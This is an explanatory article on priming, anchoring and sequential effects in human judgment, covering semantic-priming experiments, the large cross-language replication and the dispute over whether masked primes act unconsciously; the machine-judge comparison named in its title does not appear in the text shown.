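# Priming, anchoring and order effects in human judgment: the evidence, the failed replications and the comparison with machine judges

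## What do priming, anchoring and sequential effects mean?

Priming, anchoring and sequential effects are three ways that something a person has just seen, read or rated changes a later response. Psychologists have studied them since the 1970s or earlier, mostly in separate literatures. Researchers now also look for them in language-model judges, which are language models used to score or compare pieces of work.

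People deciding as fast as possible whether strings of letters are real words will generally recognise "doctor" sooner after "nurse" than after "cat". *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain priming by meaning. *Anchoring effect* (Mussweiler, Englich and Strack) illustrates anchoring with a classroom exercise. An experimenter asks whether the mean winter temperature in Antarctica is higher or lower than −17 °C, and then asks for a best estimate. People who start from a higher number give a higher estimate. An examiner who marks a weak essay more harshly because it follows a brilliant one shows a sequential effect. *Marking consistency over time* (Pinot de Moira, Massey and colleagues) attributes this finding to a 1997 study by Spear, who also found that good work gained from following poor work.

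### The basic terms

The *prime* is the earlier stimulus, whose influence the experimenter is testing, and the *target* is the later one, to which the person responds. *On the other side of the mirror* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2014) breaks a typical priming experiment into four steps: the experimenter presents a prime, the prime activates an idea in the person's mind, that idea activates others, and those change what the person does. In *semantic priming*, people respond faster to a word because a word related in meaning came before it, and the effect is usually small and short-lived.

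*Behavioural priming*, which many authors call social priming, is the much bolder claim that an incidental reminder of an idea changes later judgments or actions. On this view, reading words about old age could make someone walk more slowly. People often confuse the two kinds of priming, probably because they share a vocabulary and the notion of spreading activation. But good evidence that primes change the speed of a key press does little to support the claim that they change walking speed.

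An *anchor* is a number that a person considers before making an estimate, and toward which the estimate then shifts. In the usual procedure, the person first judges whether the unknown quantity is higher or lower than the anchor, then estimates it. Experimenters often stress that the number is arbitrary, as in the best-known demonstration, where it appeared to come from a wheel of fortune. An *incidental anchor* is a number that the person encounters, for example by copying it out in an unrelated task, but is not asked to compare with anything. The distinction between anchoring and priming is less clear here, and some researchers call the supposed effect of an incidental anchor *numeric priming*.

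Sequential effects, or order effects, arise when people judge a series of similar things. In a *previous-item effect*, the item or response immediately before influences the current judgment. In a *position effect*, judgments drift with place in the sequence, whatever the preceding item was. For example, Griffiths, a psychologist at Nottingham Trent University, wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that markers gave higher marks to essays they read early in a pile than to essays near the end. If the pile is alphabetical, this puts students late in the alphabet at a disadvantage.

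Previous-item and position effects are easy to confuse. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, drew on a study in which people chose among identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the right-most pair. This looks like a pure position effect, but Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, suggest that comparisons between neighbouring pairs could explain it. If people inspect the pairs from left to right and switch to the current pair whenever it seems no worse than the one before, they will always end up choosing the right-most of several identical pairs.

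*Assimilation* is a judgment moving toward what came before, and *contrast* is a judgment moving away from it. An estimate that drifts toward an anchor is a case of assimilation, and the harshly marked essay is a case of contrast. In a long run of marks for items in random order, a positive correlation between each mark and the one before it points to assimilation, and a negative correlation points to contrast. The order needs to be random because, if organisers put weak candidates first and strong ones last, neighbouring candidates will get similar marks even if earlier candidates have no influence on the marker.

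The three families differ in what the person does with the earlier stimulus. A prime usually needs no answer, or an answer to an unrelated task. In the standard anchoring procedure, the anchor makes the person think briefly about the same quantity they are about to estimate. In a sequence of ratings, each item is first a target and then a prime for the next, so the influence can arise in ordinary work without an experimenter. The effects also differ in direction, since anchoring is assimilation by definition, while sequential effects can be assimilation or contrast. In *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017) note that early experiments on essay marking mostly found contrast, but their own study of records from a real examination found assimilation.

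### Four meanings of "unconscious"

Much of the interest in these effects comes from the suggestion that they happen unconsciously. "Unconsciously" can mean at least four different things, and much of the controversy comes from treating them as one.

An *unnoticed stimulus* is one that the person does not perceive at all. Experimenters try to produce this with a *masked prime*, which they flash so briefly, with another image before or after it, that people report not seeing it. Such reports are weak evidence, because cautious people say "no" when they are unsure. A better measure is *sensitivity*, written d′, which captures how well responses distinguish two kinds of stimulus. The experimenter mixes trials that contain a prime with trials that do not, and converts the rates of "yes" answers into standard-deviation units:

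d′ = z(rate of "yes" when the prime is there) − z(rate of "yes" when it is not)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve below which a proportion p of the area lies. A d′ of zero means performance at chance. A viewer who says "yes" on 20% of trials with a prime and 5% of trials without one denies seeing the prime four times out of five when it appears, yet has a d′ of about 0.8, well above chance.

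An *unnoticed influence* occurs when a person sees the stimulus but does not realise that it affected their response. Nisbett and Wilson distinguished this from failing to notice the stimulus, and most social psychologists who study priming have followed them. Doyen and colleagues point out that participants in the walking experiment had to read the words about ageing to do the task, so the only thing they could have missed was the link between the words and their walking pace.

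Researchers usually find out whether people noticed an influence by asking them at the end of the session. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people answer such questions from a general theory about what is likely to affect them, not from direct access to their own thinking. A "no" may therefore mean only that the person finds the influence implausible. *The perspectival shift* criticises definitions of "unconscious" based on what people fail to report for a similar reason, since these depend partly on how participants see themselves. The question may also ask about the wrong influence. The people choosing stockings denied that position had swayed them, and if Newell and Shanks are right about the comparisons, their denial was accurate.

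The other two meanings concern control. In *Automaticity*, Moors (2016) says that a person controls a process when they have a goal about it, such as starting or stopping it, and that goal brings about the intended result. An *unintended influence* starts without the person having a goal to start it. For example, an examiner may use the previous essay as a yardstick without deciding to. An *irresistible influence* persists although the person is trying to stop it. Many unintended influences are quite easy to resist once someone points them out. In *Understanding Priming Effects in Social Psychology*, Molden (2014) reports that when people recognise that a prime might be affecting their judgment, the effect often disappears or even reverses.

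These meanings are partly linked. Someone who did not notice a stimulus can hardly have noticed its influence or intended to use it, which is one reason researchers use masked primes to show that a process is automatic. The reverse does not follow, because people can notice a stimulus and still be influenced by it unintentionally, as happens in anchoring. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) warned people that a number might distort their estimates, but the estimates still shifted toward it. They took this as a sign that anchoring is nonconscious. The result is decent evidence that the influence is unintended and hard to resist. It does not show that the number went unnoticed, because it was in plain view and, by their own account, affected estimates only if people paid it enough attention. It also does not show that people were unaware that anchors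 can influence them, since the warning had just told them so.

Even "irresistible" is probably too strong. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a pooled analysis of the literature, indicates that incentives and deliberate attempts at correction are associated with smaller anchoring effects. However, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, again found no sign that a warning reduces anchoring.

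In *What We Talk about When We Talk about Unconscious Processing*, Rothkirch and Hesselmann (2017) suggest using "subliminal" for the processing of masked stimuli and "implicit" for cases where people see the stimulus but do not realise how it affects them. Few authors make the distinction this carefully, so it is worth checking what the experimenters tested before accepting a claim about unconscious influence.

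### The statistical vocabulary

Nearly all the evidence is a difference between averages, which an experimenter can measure in two ways. In a *between-groups* comparison, the experimenter randomly assigns people to different primes and compares the groups. In a *within-person* comparison, the same person goes through both conditions. Within-person designs are usually far more sensitive, because a slow reader is slow in both conditions and the slowness cancels out. Mussweiler and colleagues estimate that about 20 participants are enough to show anchoring if each person answers some questions with high anchors and some with low ones. Semantic priming also suits within-person designs, since one reader can respond to hundreds of word pairs. In behavioural priming, each person typically gets one prime and performs one action, so the experimenter has to compare groups and needs many more people.

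*Effect size* expresses the difference between groups on a common scale. The usual measure, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical distance of individual scores from their average. A close relative, g, includes a small correction for small samples. In an experiment by Yeates, clinicians scored videos of first-year doctors. They gave a good performance an average of 5.01 if they had just watched a poor one, and 4.36 without that comparison. The difference of 0.65 points gave a d of 1.3, which is very large by the standards of psychology and implies a standard deviation of about half a point. If scores follow a bell curve, a clinician drawn at random from the first group would give the performance a higher score than one drawn from the second about four times in five.

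By convention, a result is *statistically significant* if a difference at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time when the true effect is zero. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. The interval for the 4.36 above is 4.14 to 4.60.

*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will produce a significant result when the effect is real. As a rule of thumb, a comparison of two groups needs about 16/d² people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. That is about ten people per group for d = 1.3, 100 for d = 0.4 and 400 for d = 0.2. A small study that finds no significant effect may therefore be only weak evidence that the effect is absent.

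Small studies that do find an effect can also mislead. With 20 people per group, a difference reaches significance only if the observed d is at least 0.64. If the true effect is 0.2, every significant result in the right direction overstates it more than threefold. This would be harmless if everyone could read all the studies, but journals favour significant results and many null results go unpublished, a tendency called *publication bias*. Researchers can make it worse, often in good faith, by trying several analyses and reporting the one that gave a significant result. The main defence is *preregistration*, in which researchers publicly fix their hypotheses and analyses before they see the data, leaving less room to adjust the plan to the result.

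A *close replication* repeats a study, following the original method as exactly as possible, to test whether a particular finding is believable. A *conceptual replication* deliberately changes the method to test whether the idea holds elsewhere. When one fails, it is hard to know whether the idea or the change in method was at fault. Close replications can also fail for uninteresting reasons, such as low statistical power. There is no single test of whether a replication succeeded. Mac Giolla and colleagues use several criteria, including whether the new effect is significant, whether it goes in the original direction, and how its size compares with the first estimate.

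In a *multi-laboratory replication*, many teams follow one agreed procedure and pool their data. This gives high statistical power and shows whether the effect varies between places by more than chance would produce, which matters when defenders of a finding say that it depends on local conditions. A *meta-analysis* is a statistical average of existing studies that gives more weight to the more precise ones. It can draw on hundreds of experiments, but it includes whatever bias they contain. Analysts can correct for missing studies, but Mac Giolla and colleagues caution that no correction is perfect, because how well each one works depends on unknown facts, such as how many researchers biased their analyses.

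## Does reading one word speed up the next?

Reading one word speeds up the next when the two are related in meaning, though usually by only a few hundredths of a second. Experimenters mostly measure this with the *lexical decision task*, in which a person sees a string of letters and presses one key if it is a real word and another if it is not. A computer records the time from the appearance of the string to the key press. Most people get most answers right, so experimenters look mainly at how long they take.

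### The original experiment

Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, gave 12 high-school students a two-string version of the task. Each trial began with the word READY and then an empty box for one second. Two strings in capital letters then appeared in the box, one above the other. The student pressed "yes" if both were words and "no" otherwise, and learned immediately whether the answer was right. Each student started with $3, and lost three cents for every error and one cent for every second of average response time in a block of trials.

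The nonwords were pronounceable and mostly one letter away from a real word, like MARB, so students could not reject them at a glance. The related pairs, such as BREAD–BUTTER and NURSE–DOCTOR, came from published lists of the words people most often give in response to another word. Meyer and Schvaneveldt made the unrelated pairs by reshuffling the same words into combinations such as BREAD–DOCTOR and NURSE–BUTTER, so faster responses to the related pairs could not be due to shorter or more common words.

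Students took 855 milliseconds on average to say "yes" to related pairs and 940 to unrelated ones, a difference of 85 milliseconds. Eleven of the 12 students showed a difference of more than 30 milliseconds. They made no more errors on the related pairs, so they were not gaining speed by being careless. In a second experiment, 12 other students pressed "same" if the strings were both words or both nonwords, and "different" otherwise. They responded 117 milliseconds faster to related pairs. Neither task requires thinking about what the words mean, so it is rather surprising that meaning affects response time at all.

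Both strings appeared together, but Meyer and Schvaneveldt inferred that students read the top one first and stopped if it was not a word. They based this on the "no" trials, where students needed 1,087 milliseconds to reject a word above a nonword, but only 904 when the nonword was on top. In a pair of real words, then, the top word was the prime and the bottom word the target. Later experimenters have usually shown the prime before the target, which lets them control the time between the two. Some also mask the prime so that people report not seeing it, but in the experiments described here everyone could read both words.

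The words "bread" and "butter" are related in meaning and also appear together in sentences. *The influence of prime characteristics in semantic priming* points out that these two relations are hard to separate because words with related meanings tend to occur in the same contexts. Heyman (2018) uses "semantic priming" for both, and the term covers both here.

### Spreading activation and expectation

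The standard explanation is *spreading activation*, which assumes that memory is a network in which related concepts lie close together. Reading "nurse" activates that concept, and some of the activation passes to neighbours such as "doctor". If "doctor" then appears, its concept is already partly active, so the person recognises the word sooner.

Meyer and Schvaneveldt considered this idea, but also suggested that memory might work like a magnetic tape, which a machine can read at only one place at a time. Moving from BREAD to BUTTER would then take less time than moving from BREAD to DOCTOR. They thought the tape might better explain why students said "different" 68 milliseconds faster when a word was above a nonword than when it was below. If readers start each trial at the part of the tape that holds familiar words, a word followed by a nonword needs one long move, while a nonword followed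 by a word needs two. They acknowledged that they could not decide between the two accounts from their data.

Someone who sees "nurse" may also guess that a medical word is coming and prepare for it. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologist James Neely separated this kind of expectation from relatedness in meaning. He told participants that after the prime "body" the target would usually be part of a building, such as "door". They therefore expected "door", which is unrelated to "body", but not "heart", which is related. Some trials began with a row of Xs instead of a prime, as a baseline.

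The outcome depended on the interval between the appearance of the prime and the target, which psychologists call the *stimulus onset asynchrony*. At 250 milliseconds, people recognised "heart" faster than at baseline but were no faster on "door". At 700 milliseconds or more, they were faster than baseline on "door" and slower on "heart". Neely concluded that priming has two components. Spreading activation is fast, does not depend on instructions, and speeds up recognition of related words without slowing down any others. Expectation takes longer to build up, depends on instructions, and slows recognition when the guess is wrong.

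Later experiments, reported in *Processing Facilitation in a Lexical Decision Task*, gave results similar to Neely's, except that some slowing appeared with an interval of only 200 milliseconds, when the component that causes no slowing should have been working alone. The experiments also suggested that response bias produced some of the effect. Nonwords are not related to anything, so a person who notices that a string is related to the previous word can safely press "word" before they finish checking that it is one. But simple forms of bias could not explain the whole effect.

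*A double prime test of spreading activation in semantic priming* challenges the theory more directly. Participants saw two primes and then a target, and decided which of two similar words, such as "war" and "wax", the target was. In one condition each prime was related to one of the alternatives ("soldier" and "candle"), and in the other neither was. Spreading activation predicts better performance with the related primes, since one of them always matches the target. Four experiments with 94 participants found no advantage. The paper's alternative explanation is that a prime biases the later decision and leaves the target's activation in memory unchanged. On that view, two primes that favour different answers would presumably cancel out. This null result comes from a modest sample and a task that differs from ordinary lexical decision, so it is not enough to overturn spreading activation,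 but it does suggest that the cause of semantic priming is much less certain than its existence.

### The effect in 19 languages

Much of the evidence came from small samples and from English. The largest test across languages is *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, 2026). It is a *registered report*, which means the journal reviewed and accepted the plan before anyone collected data. Laboratories in 41 countries and territories gathered responses in 30 languages, and 19 of the languages reached the minimum sample. Buchanan and colleagues analysed the 25,163 participants who completed at least 100 trials and got at least 80% right.

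Each participant worked through about 800 strings online, half of them nonwords, in a median time of 18 minutes. A cross appeared for half a second, then a string, which stayed until the person pressed a key or three seconds had passed. Participants judged every string, including the primes. The strings included 75 related pairs and 75 unrelated ones, but nothing told participants that some neighbouring strings formed a pair. This makes it harder to form expectations, which matters because more than a second usually passed between the appearance of the prime and that of the target, and in Neely's experiment that was plenty of time to prepare a guess. Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate automatic from deliberate priming.

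Buchanan and colleagues chose their word pairs by rule. In older studies, experimenters often picked pairs that looked related and kept the ones that gave the expected result in a pilot, which can easily inflate an effect. Buchanan and colleagues instead used a computer model that represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the words that appear near it in film subtitles. Words from similar contexts get similar lists, and the similarity between two words runs from 0 to 1. For each language, they took the 10,000 most frequent nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs and found the five words most similar to each. They then selected 1,000 pairs, favouring those with translations in most of the languages, and native speakers corrected the translations.

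For the unrelated condition, Buchanan and colleagues kept the targets and reshuffled the primes, aiming for a similarity below 0.15. This worked well in most languages, but in Japanese the model's similarity scores were high for nearly all pairs, averaging 0.80, and the same happened in Serbian and Simplified Chinese. The researchers considered the Japanese values improbable and used the least similar combinations they could find. The unrelated pairs are therefore less well controlled in these three languages, which is a reason for caution about small differences between languages.

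People recognised a target 30.6 milliseconds faster after a related word than after an unrelated one, with a 95% confidence interval of 29.8 to 31.5. Dropping unusually fast and slow responses reduced the difference to 27 or 28 milliseconds. Recognising a word took about 670 milliseconds on average, so the gain is a little under 5%. Buchanan and colleagues did their main analysis in standard deviations of each person's own response times, so that slow responders would not dominate the average, and found an effect of 0.12. If response times followed a bell curve, a response after a related word would be faster than one after an unrelated word only about 53 times in 100.

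All 19 languages showed priming, with average effects from 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations and English among the lowest. The differences between languages are probably not all due to chance, since a statistical model that let the effect vary by language fitted the data better than one that did not. But they are small and may partly reflect differences between laboratories and participants.

These effects are far smaller than the 85 milliseconds in Meyer and Schvaneveldt's experiment. That experiment had only twelve students, so its estimate is imprecise, but the standard error of 19 milliseconds implies a confidence interval of roughly 43 to 127, and chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 1971 experiment also differed in that students made two decisions for each key press and all the related pairs were very strong associates. *The semantic priming project* (Hutchison, Balota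 and colleagues, 2013), the English-language forerunner of the 19-language study, gives evidence that the strength of association matters. It collected responses to 1,661 target words from 768 people. With an interval of 200 milliseconds, the effect was 0.21 standard deviations when the target was the word people most often associate with the prime, and 0.14 for weaker associates.

The same project shows that the interval alone is not enough to tell which of Neely's components is at work. The overall benefit was 25 milliseconds at an interval of 200 milliseconds and 23 at 1,200. With ordinary related pairs, spreading activation and expectation favour the same target, so the totals can look alike. Neely could separate the two only because he had made people expect the wrong word.

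### Single words and single people

An average over millions of trials can be very precise while the effect for any one word or person remains uncertain. To measure how consistent the individual effects were, Buchanan and colleagues randomly split the trials into halves, calculated priming in each half, and correlated the results. Reliability was 0.56 for single words and only 0.08 for single people, where 1 means the halves agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

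The reliability for words is higher than most earlier estimates. Heyman reported values between 0.08 and 0.35 for the Semantic Priming Project, and remarked that it is meaningless to predict noise. Buchanan and colleagues estimate that a reliability of 0.80 would take about 557 people per word in each condition. Sample size is not the only factor, because the Japanese data matched the reliability of the English data with about a fifth as many people per word. ROMEO–JULIET showed some of the strongest priming, while RESCUE–SAVE and FASHIONABLE–ELEGANT showed strong effects in the opposite direction. It would be unwise to build a theory on a handful of such pairs.

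A rough calculation helps explain the figure for people. Each participant contributed at most 75 related and 75 unrelated targets. The difference between two averages of 75 noisy responses has a standard error of about 0.16 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect. Even if everyone had the same true effect of 0.12, nearly one person in four would show it in reverse by chance. The low reliability means that a session of this length is too short to show who is more susceptible to priming. It does not mean that the effect is unreal, since reliability would also be low if people hardly differed.

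This may be why comparisons between groups of people keep producing different results. *Individual differences in associative/semantic priming* reviews three studies that compared people with and without certain unusual beliefs. Believers showed more priming in one study, more priming only between indirectly related words in another, and no difference in the third. The usual advantage for related words was the only consistent result.

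### From recognition to judgment

The evidence for semantic priming is strong partly because direct replications have often used within-person comparisons with many trials in every condition, as *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* notes. An experiment that compared two groups, with only one prime and one target per person, would need more than 1,100 people per group for a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.12. It would probably need many more, because people also differ in general speed.

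In a lexical decision, "doctor" is a word whatever came before it, and the prime changes only how quickly the person says so. The results can be explained without any change in what people believe, prefer or decide to do. A claim that reading a few words alters people's opinions or conduct needs evidence that the prime changes the answers people give.

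## Can a stimulus nobody notices affect a response?

A stimulus that people report not seeing can change how fast they respond to the next one, by roughly 10 to 25 milliseconds in the best-known experiments. Whether they really saw nothing is much less certain, and most of the controversy is about how to test this.

### Masks and the standard argument

People can easily read a number that appears on a blank screen for a twentieth of a second, so hiding a prime depends mainly on the image shown before or after it, called the *mask*. In 1998 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues used random letters as the mask to test whether people can grasp the size of a number without seeing it. Participants saw random letters for 71 milliseconds, a prime for 43, more random letters for 71, and then a target for 200. Primes and targets were 1, 4, 6 or 9, as digits or as words. Participants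 pressed one key if the target was larger than five and another if it was smaller.

On *congruent* trials the prime and the target were on the same side of five, and on *incongruent* trials they were on opposite sides. Twelve people did 512 trials each and responded 24 milliseconds faster on congruent trials. This is an *indirect task*, because the person answers a question about the target while the experimenter looks for an effect of the prime. In a *direct task*, the person answers a question about the prime. Other participants tried to say whether a prime was present, or whether it was a number or a random string. Their d′ was only 0.2 to 0.3, which did not differ significantly from zero with six or seven people per task.

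According to the standard argument for unconscious processing, if a prime changes people's response times but they cannot say what it was, they must have processed it without being aware of it. Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet, in *Mechanisms of Masked Priming* (2009), pooled the experiments that used masked primes, found significant priming, and concluded that unconsciously presented information can influence behaviour.

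One estimate in the meta-analysis was d = 0.80, much larger than the 0.12 that Buchanan and colleagues found for visible words, but the two figures are probably in different units. The 0.12 is the effect as a fraction of the spread in each person's single response times. In within-person experiments, d usually means the average effect divided by its spread between people. That spread is small because each person's effect is already an average over many trials. Dehaene's 24-millisecond effect gives a d of 1.8 on this scale, although it is smaller than the 31-millisecond effect in the 19-language study. The meta-analysis also relies on the original experimenters' judgment that their participants were unaware of the primes.

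### Comparing the tasks in the same unit

Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, object that the standard argument compares two different measures. The direct task measures how accurately a person responds on single trials. The indirect task tests whether two averages differ, and averaging over thousands of trials can reveal a difference that is almost undetectable on any one of them.

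Suppose 40 people each do 100 congruent and 100 incongruent trials. They respond 10 milliseconds faster on average on congruent trials, and each person's response times vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. One person's effect has a standard error of 100 × √(2/100), or about 14 milliseconds, which is too large to detect a 10-millisecond effect reliably. If the true effect is the same for everyone, the average over 40 people has a standard error of 14/√40, or about 2.2 milliseconds. The average effect is about 4.5 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than one experiment in 10,000.

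Suppose someone guesses from a single response time whether the trial was congruent. The best rule is to guess "congruent" if the response was faster than the midpoint between the two averages. That midpoint is only 5 milliseconds, or 0.05 standard deviations, from each average, so if response times follow a bell curve, the rule is right about 52% of the time, which is a d′ of 0.1. Because the target is visible, the same guess also gives which side of five the prime was on, and it is right equally often.

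Suppose people can use exactly the same information when the experimenter asks them about the prime directly. In a direct task of 40 trials, they would get 20.8 right on average. Across all 40 people, that is 832 correct answers out of 1,600. Guessing would give 800, with a standard error of 20, so the result is 1.6 standard errors above chance, which is not significant. By the standard argument, an experimenter would conclude that participants processed the prime unconsciously, even though they had the same information in both tasks.

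With 200 trials each, the direct task would have come out 3.6 standard errors above chance, so a longer test would probably have avoided the mistake. But direct tasks are often short. Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues report in *Studying unconscious processing* (2025) that in 12 studies the direct task had 82 trials on average and the indirect task 335. *The Conscious Side of ‘Subliminal’ Linguistic Priming* (2025), a meta-analysis of research on grammar, found that tests of whether people could see the words had low statistical power, and that participants identified supposedly subliminal words more often than chance.

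For a fair comparison, the researcher has to convert the response times into a sensitivity too. *Number processing outside awareness?* (Zerweck, Kao and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple way to do this. The researcher labels every trial faster than a person's median response time "congruent" and every slower one "incongruent", then counts how many labels are right. This gives a d′ for the indirect task, which can be tested against the d′ from the direct task. If the standard argument is correct, the indirect task should have the higher d′.

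Meyen and colleagues repeated Dehaene's number experiment with 24 people, who each did 256 trials of each task. In the direct task, people said correctly whether the prime was larger or smaller than five 54.9% of the time, a d′ of 0.26. This is close to the original figures, but with the larger sample it was clearly different from chance. When they cut their data down to seven people and 112 trials, as in one of the original direct tasks, the result was no longer significant. In the indirect task, people responded 12 milliseconds faster on congruent trials, a highly significant effect. But sorting trials by response time was correct only 54.9% of the time, a d′ of 0.25, so the response times contained no more information about the prime than people's own guesses.

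Zerweck and colleagues then varied the contrast and duration of the primes, in case the original settings had missed conditions where sensitivity is higher in the indirect task. They found no such conditions in three experiments. Sensitivity was about equally poor in both tasks when the primes were hard to see, and higher in the direct task when they were easy to see.

### The reanalysis of 15 studies

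For many older studies, nobody can obtain the single response times any more. Meyen and colleagues therefore worked out how to estimate the sensitivity from the published statistics. Leaving out a small-sample correction, the formula is:

d′ ≈ t × √((q² + 4/K) / N)

Here t is the average effect divided by its standard error, N is the number of people and K is the number of trials each person did. The term q² is the variance of the effect between people, relative to the variance between one person's trials. In the invented experiment, t is 4.47, N is 40, K is 200 and q² is zero, so the formula recovers the d′ of 0.1. For a fixed d′, t grows with the number of people or trials, so a large t can come from a tiny sensitivity.

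Meyen and colleagues applied this method to 15 influential studies, cited 3,277 times in total. The studies claimed an advantage for the indirect task in 44 comparisons. Meyen and colleagues found a significant advantage in eight, no significant difference in 35, and a significant advantage for the direct task in one. No study showed the advantage in every condition where it was claimed. The method favored the original claims, because they chose the largest plausible value of q², which raises the estimated sensitivity of the indirect task.

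The 35 inconclusive comparisons don't show that the advantage is absent. For Dehaene's experiment, the estimated difference in d′ was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.35, so the data are compatible with no advantage and with a fairly large one. Eight significant results are also more than the roughly one expected by chance in 44 comparisons. But two of the five studies behind those eight used methods that lower scores on the direct task. One excluded people who did well on it, and the other required people to remember the prime while they responded to the target. Meyen and colleagues accept that a real advantage may exist for some stimuli, and mention a 2002 experiment with coloured primes that found a clear one.

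Some researchers object that sorting response times into "fast" and "slow" throws information away, which makes it harder to detect an advantage for the indirect task. Meyen and colleagues answer that the direct task also forces people into one of two answers, however confident they are, so the sorting puts the tasks on an equal footing. A deeper objection is that people might guess correctly in the direct task because of unconscious processing, in which case equal sensitivities would not show that anyone consciously saw the prime. The reanalysis therefore undermines the usual evidence for unconscious priming without proving that the priming was conscious.

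### Picking out the unaware

When some people do better than chance on the direct task, researchers often drop them and analyse the rest. The psychologist David Shanks warned in 2017 that this can make conscious processing look unconscious through *regression to the mean*. A person's score on a short test depends partly on luck, so the lowest scorers include many people who were unlucky and would do better on a second test.

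In the invented experiment, everyone has a 52% chance of identifying the prime on each trial. If the researcher keeps only people who got 20 or fewer right out of 40, a little under half remain, with an average score of about 45%. They look unaware of the prime, but they still show the full 10 milliseconds of priming, and on a second test they would average 52%.

In 2012, Sklar and colleagues reported that people can read and do arithmetic unconsciously. Shanks and Newell point out in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making* that most of the participants performed above chance when asked about the hidden stimuli, and that the evidence for unconscious processing appeared only after the researchers excluded those participants.

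Other researchers keep all the participants but analyse only the trials on which they gave the lowest rating for how clearly they saw the prime. Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer (2024), in *Functional dissociations versus post-hoc selection*, object to this using data from an experiment in their own laboratory. Participants identified the prime correctly on 59% of the trials they rated lowest, 93% of those they rated highest, and 69% overall. The overall figure corresponds to a d′ of about 1, which is far too high to call the primes invisible.

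Their explanation is that each trial gives a person noisy evidence about which prime appeared. When that evidence falls near the border between the two possibilities, the person is unsure and gives a low rating. This will sometimes happen however visible the primes are. Selecting the low-rated trials therefore collects ambiguous ones and does not establish a condition in which people cannot see the primes. The argument assumes that trials differ only in noise. If people really switch between seeing and not seeing, their ratings may pick out a different kind of trial, but researchers need independent evidence for that switch.

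### Alternatives to proving zero awareness

Schmidt and colleagues recommend looking for a *double dissociation*, in which a single change to the experiment makes priming stronger and identification of the prime worse, instead of searching for people or trials with zero awareness. The standard example uses *metacontrast*, where the mask fits closely around the outline of the prime. Vorberg and colleagues (2003) found that a longer interval between the prime and the mask strengthened priming even when people became worse at identifying the prime. If priming and identification depended on the same conscious information, and more of it always helped both, they should have risen and fallen together.

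A double dissociation is probably the best evidence that a masked stimulus can affect a response through something other than what people consciously perceive. It does not require anyone to be completely unaware of the stimulus, and a more precise direct task makes it more convincing. However, some theorists argue that a single process can also produce a double dissociation, and Stockart and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found the pattern with simple stimuli. Meyen and Franz, in *Better evidence for unconscious priming*, propose combining it with the comparison of sensitivities.

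It is also evidence of fairly simple processing. Schmidt and colleagues think that the prime starts a fast wave of activity that reaches the motor system before the slower masking process can stop it. Because the person has learned which key goes with each stimulus, the prime can start the key press without the person understanding anything about it. This may also explain part of the effect in Dehaene's experiment, where the same four numbers served as primes and targets and people had already pressed the right key for each many times.

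*Graded awareness scales* let people give finer reports than "yes" or "no". The Perceptual Awareness Scale has four answers: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear experience. This should catch some faint impressions, but a cautious person may still choose a lower step than a bold person who saw the same thing.

A non-significant result cannot show that sensitivity is zero. *Bayesian tests* address this problem with a *Bayes factor*, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another does. In the invented direct task, the 832 correct answers out of 1,600 are 3.6 times as likely if people can identify the prime 52% of the time as if they are guessing. The result that looked like chance is therefore modest evidence against chance. This comparison works only because the size of the priming effect suggested 52% as the alternative. Meyen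 and colleagues warn that Bayesian methods do not help if researchers still analyse the two tasks separately.

Unconscious effects might also exist but cancel out in the average, if a prime speeds up some people and slows down others. *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* (Yaron, Faivre and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in 26 null results from 470 participants, using five statistical tests that can detect effects in opposite directions. The tests found no reliable sign of hidden effects. Two of them did find hidden effects in null results from other areas of psychology, though flaws in the experiments may have caused some of these effects. The lack of hidden effects in the unconscious processing data supports the view that many of those null results are real, but it does not bear on the studies that did find priming.

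### The 2025 recommendations

Stockart and colleagues are 32 researchers, including Meyen and Shanks, with very different views. Over three meetings they produced ten recommendations, each supported by at least two-thirds of the group. They recommend collecting people's reports as well as their answers to a forced choice about the feature that is meant to do the priming. In the number experiment, this means asking whether the prime was larger or smaller than five, since naming the exact digit is harder and would make people look less aware than they were. They also recommend including trials with no prime, running enough trials in both tasks, and explaining why wrongly classifying people or trials as "unaware" cannot account for the results.

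About 78% of the group preferred the Perceptual Awareness Scale to other ways of collecting reports. The group agreed slightly less than usual on whether a "brief glimpse" counts as seeing the prime. Most thought it did, but a minority argued that someone can glimpse a shape without knowing whether it was a number larger than five.

The recommendation to collect all the measures on every trial, where possible, is more controversial. It is meant to catch moment-to-moment changes in awareness that a separate test would miss. But Schmidt and colleagues report that when people had to respond to the target, identify the prime and rate its visibility on each trial, they responded to the target 160 milliseconds more slowly. Priming had grown with the interval between prime and mask when people did one task at a time, but now it shrank, and the double dissociation disappeared. So it seems unwise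 to follow this recommendation without first checking whether the extra questions change the effect.

The group could not agree on nine other issues, including whether researchers must show that the indirect task has the higher sensitivity. In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, the philosopher Phillips expects "only modest progress and minimal consensus" even if everyone adopts the recommendations. In many experiments, people identify a stimulus better than chance while denying that they saw it. Some researchers call this unconscious perception, while others think that people had a weak experience and were too cautious to report it. Phillips argues that no measurement can show which explanation is right without a theory of how reports and correct guesses relate to consciousness.

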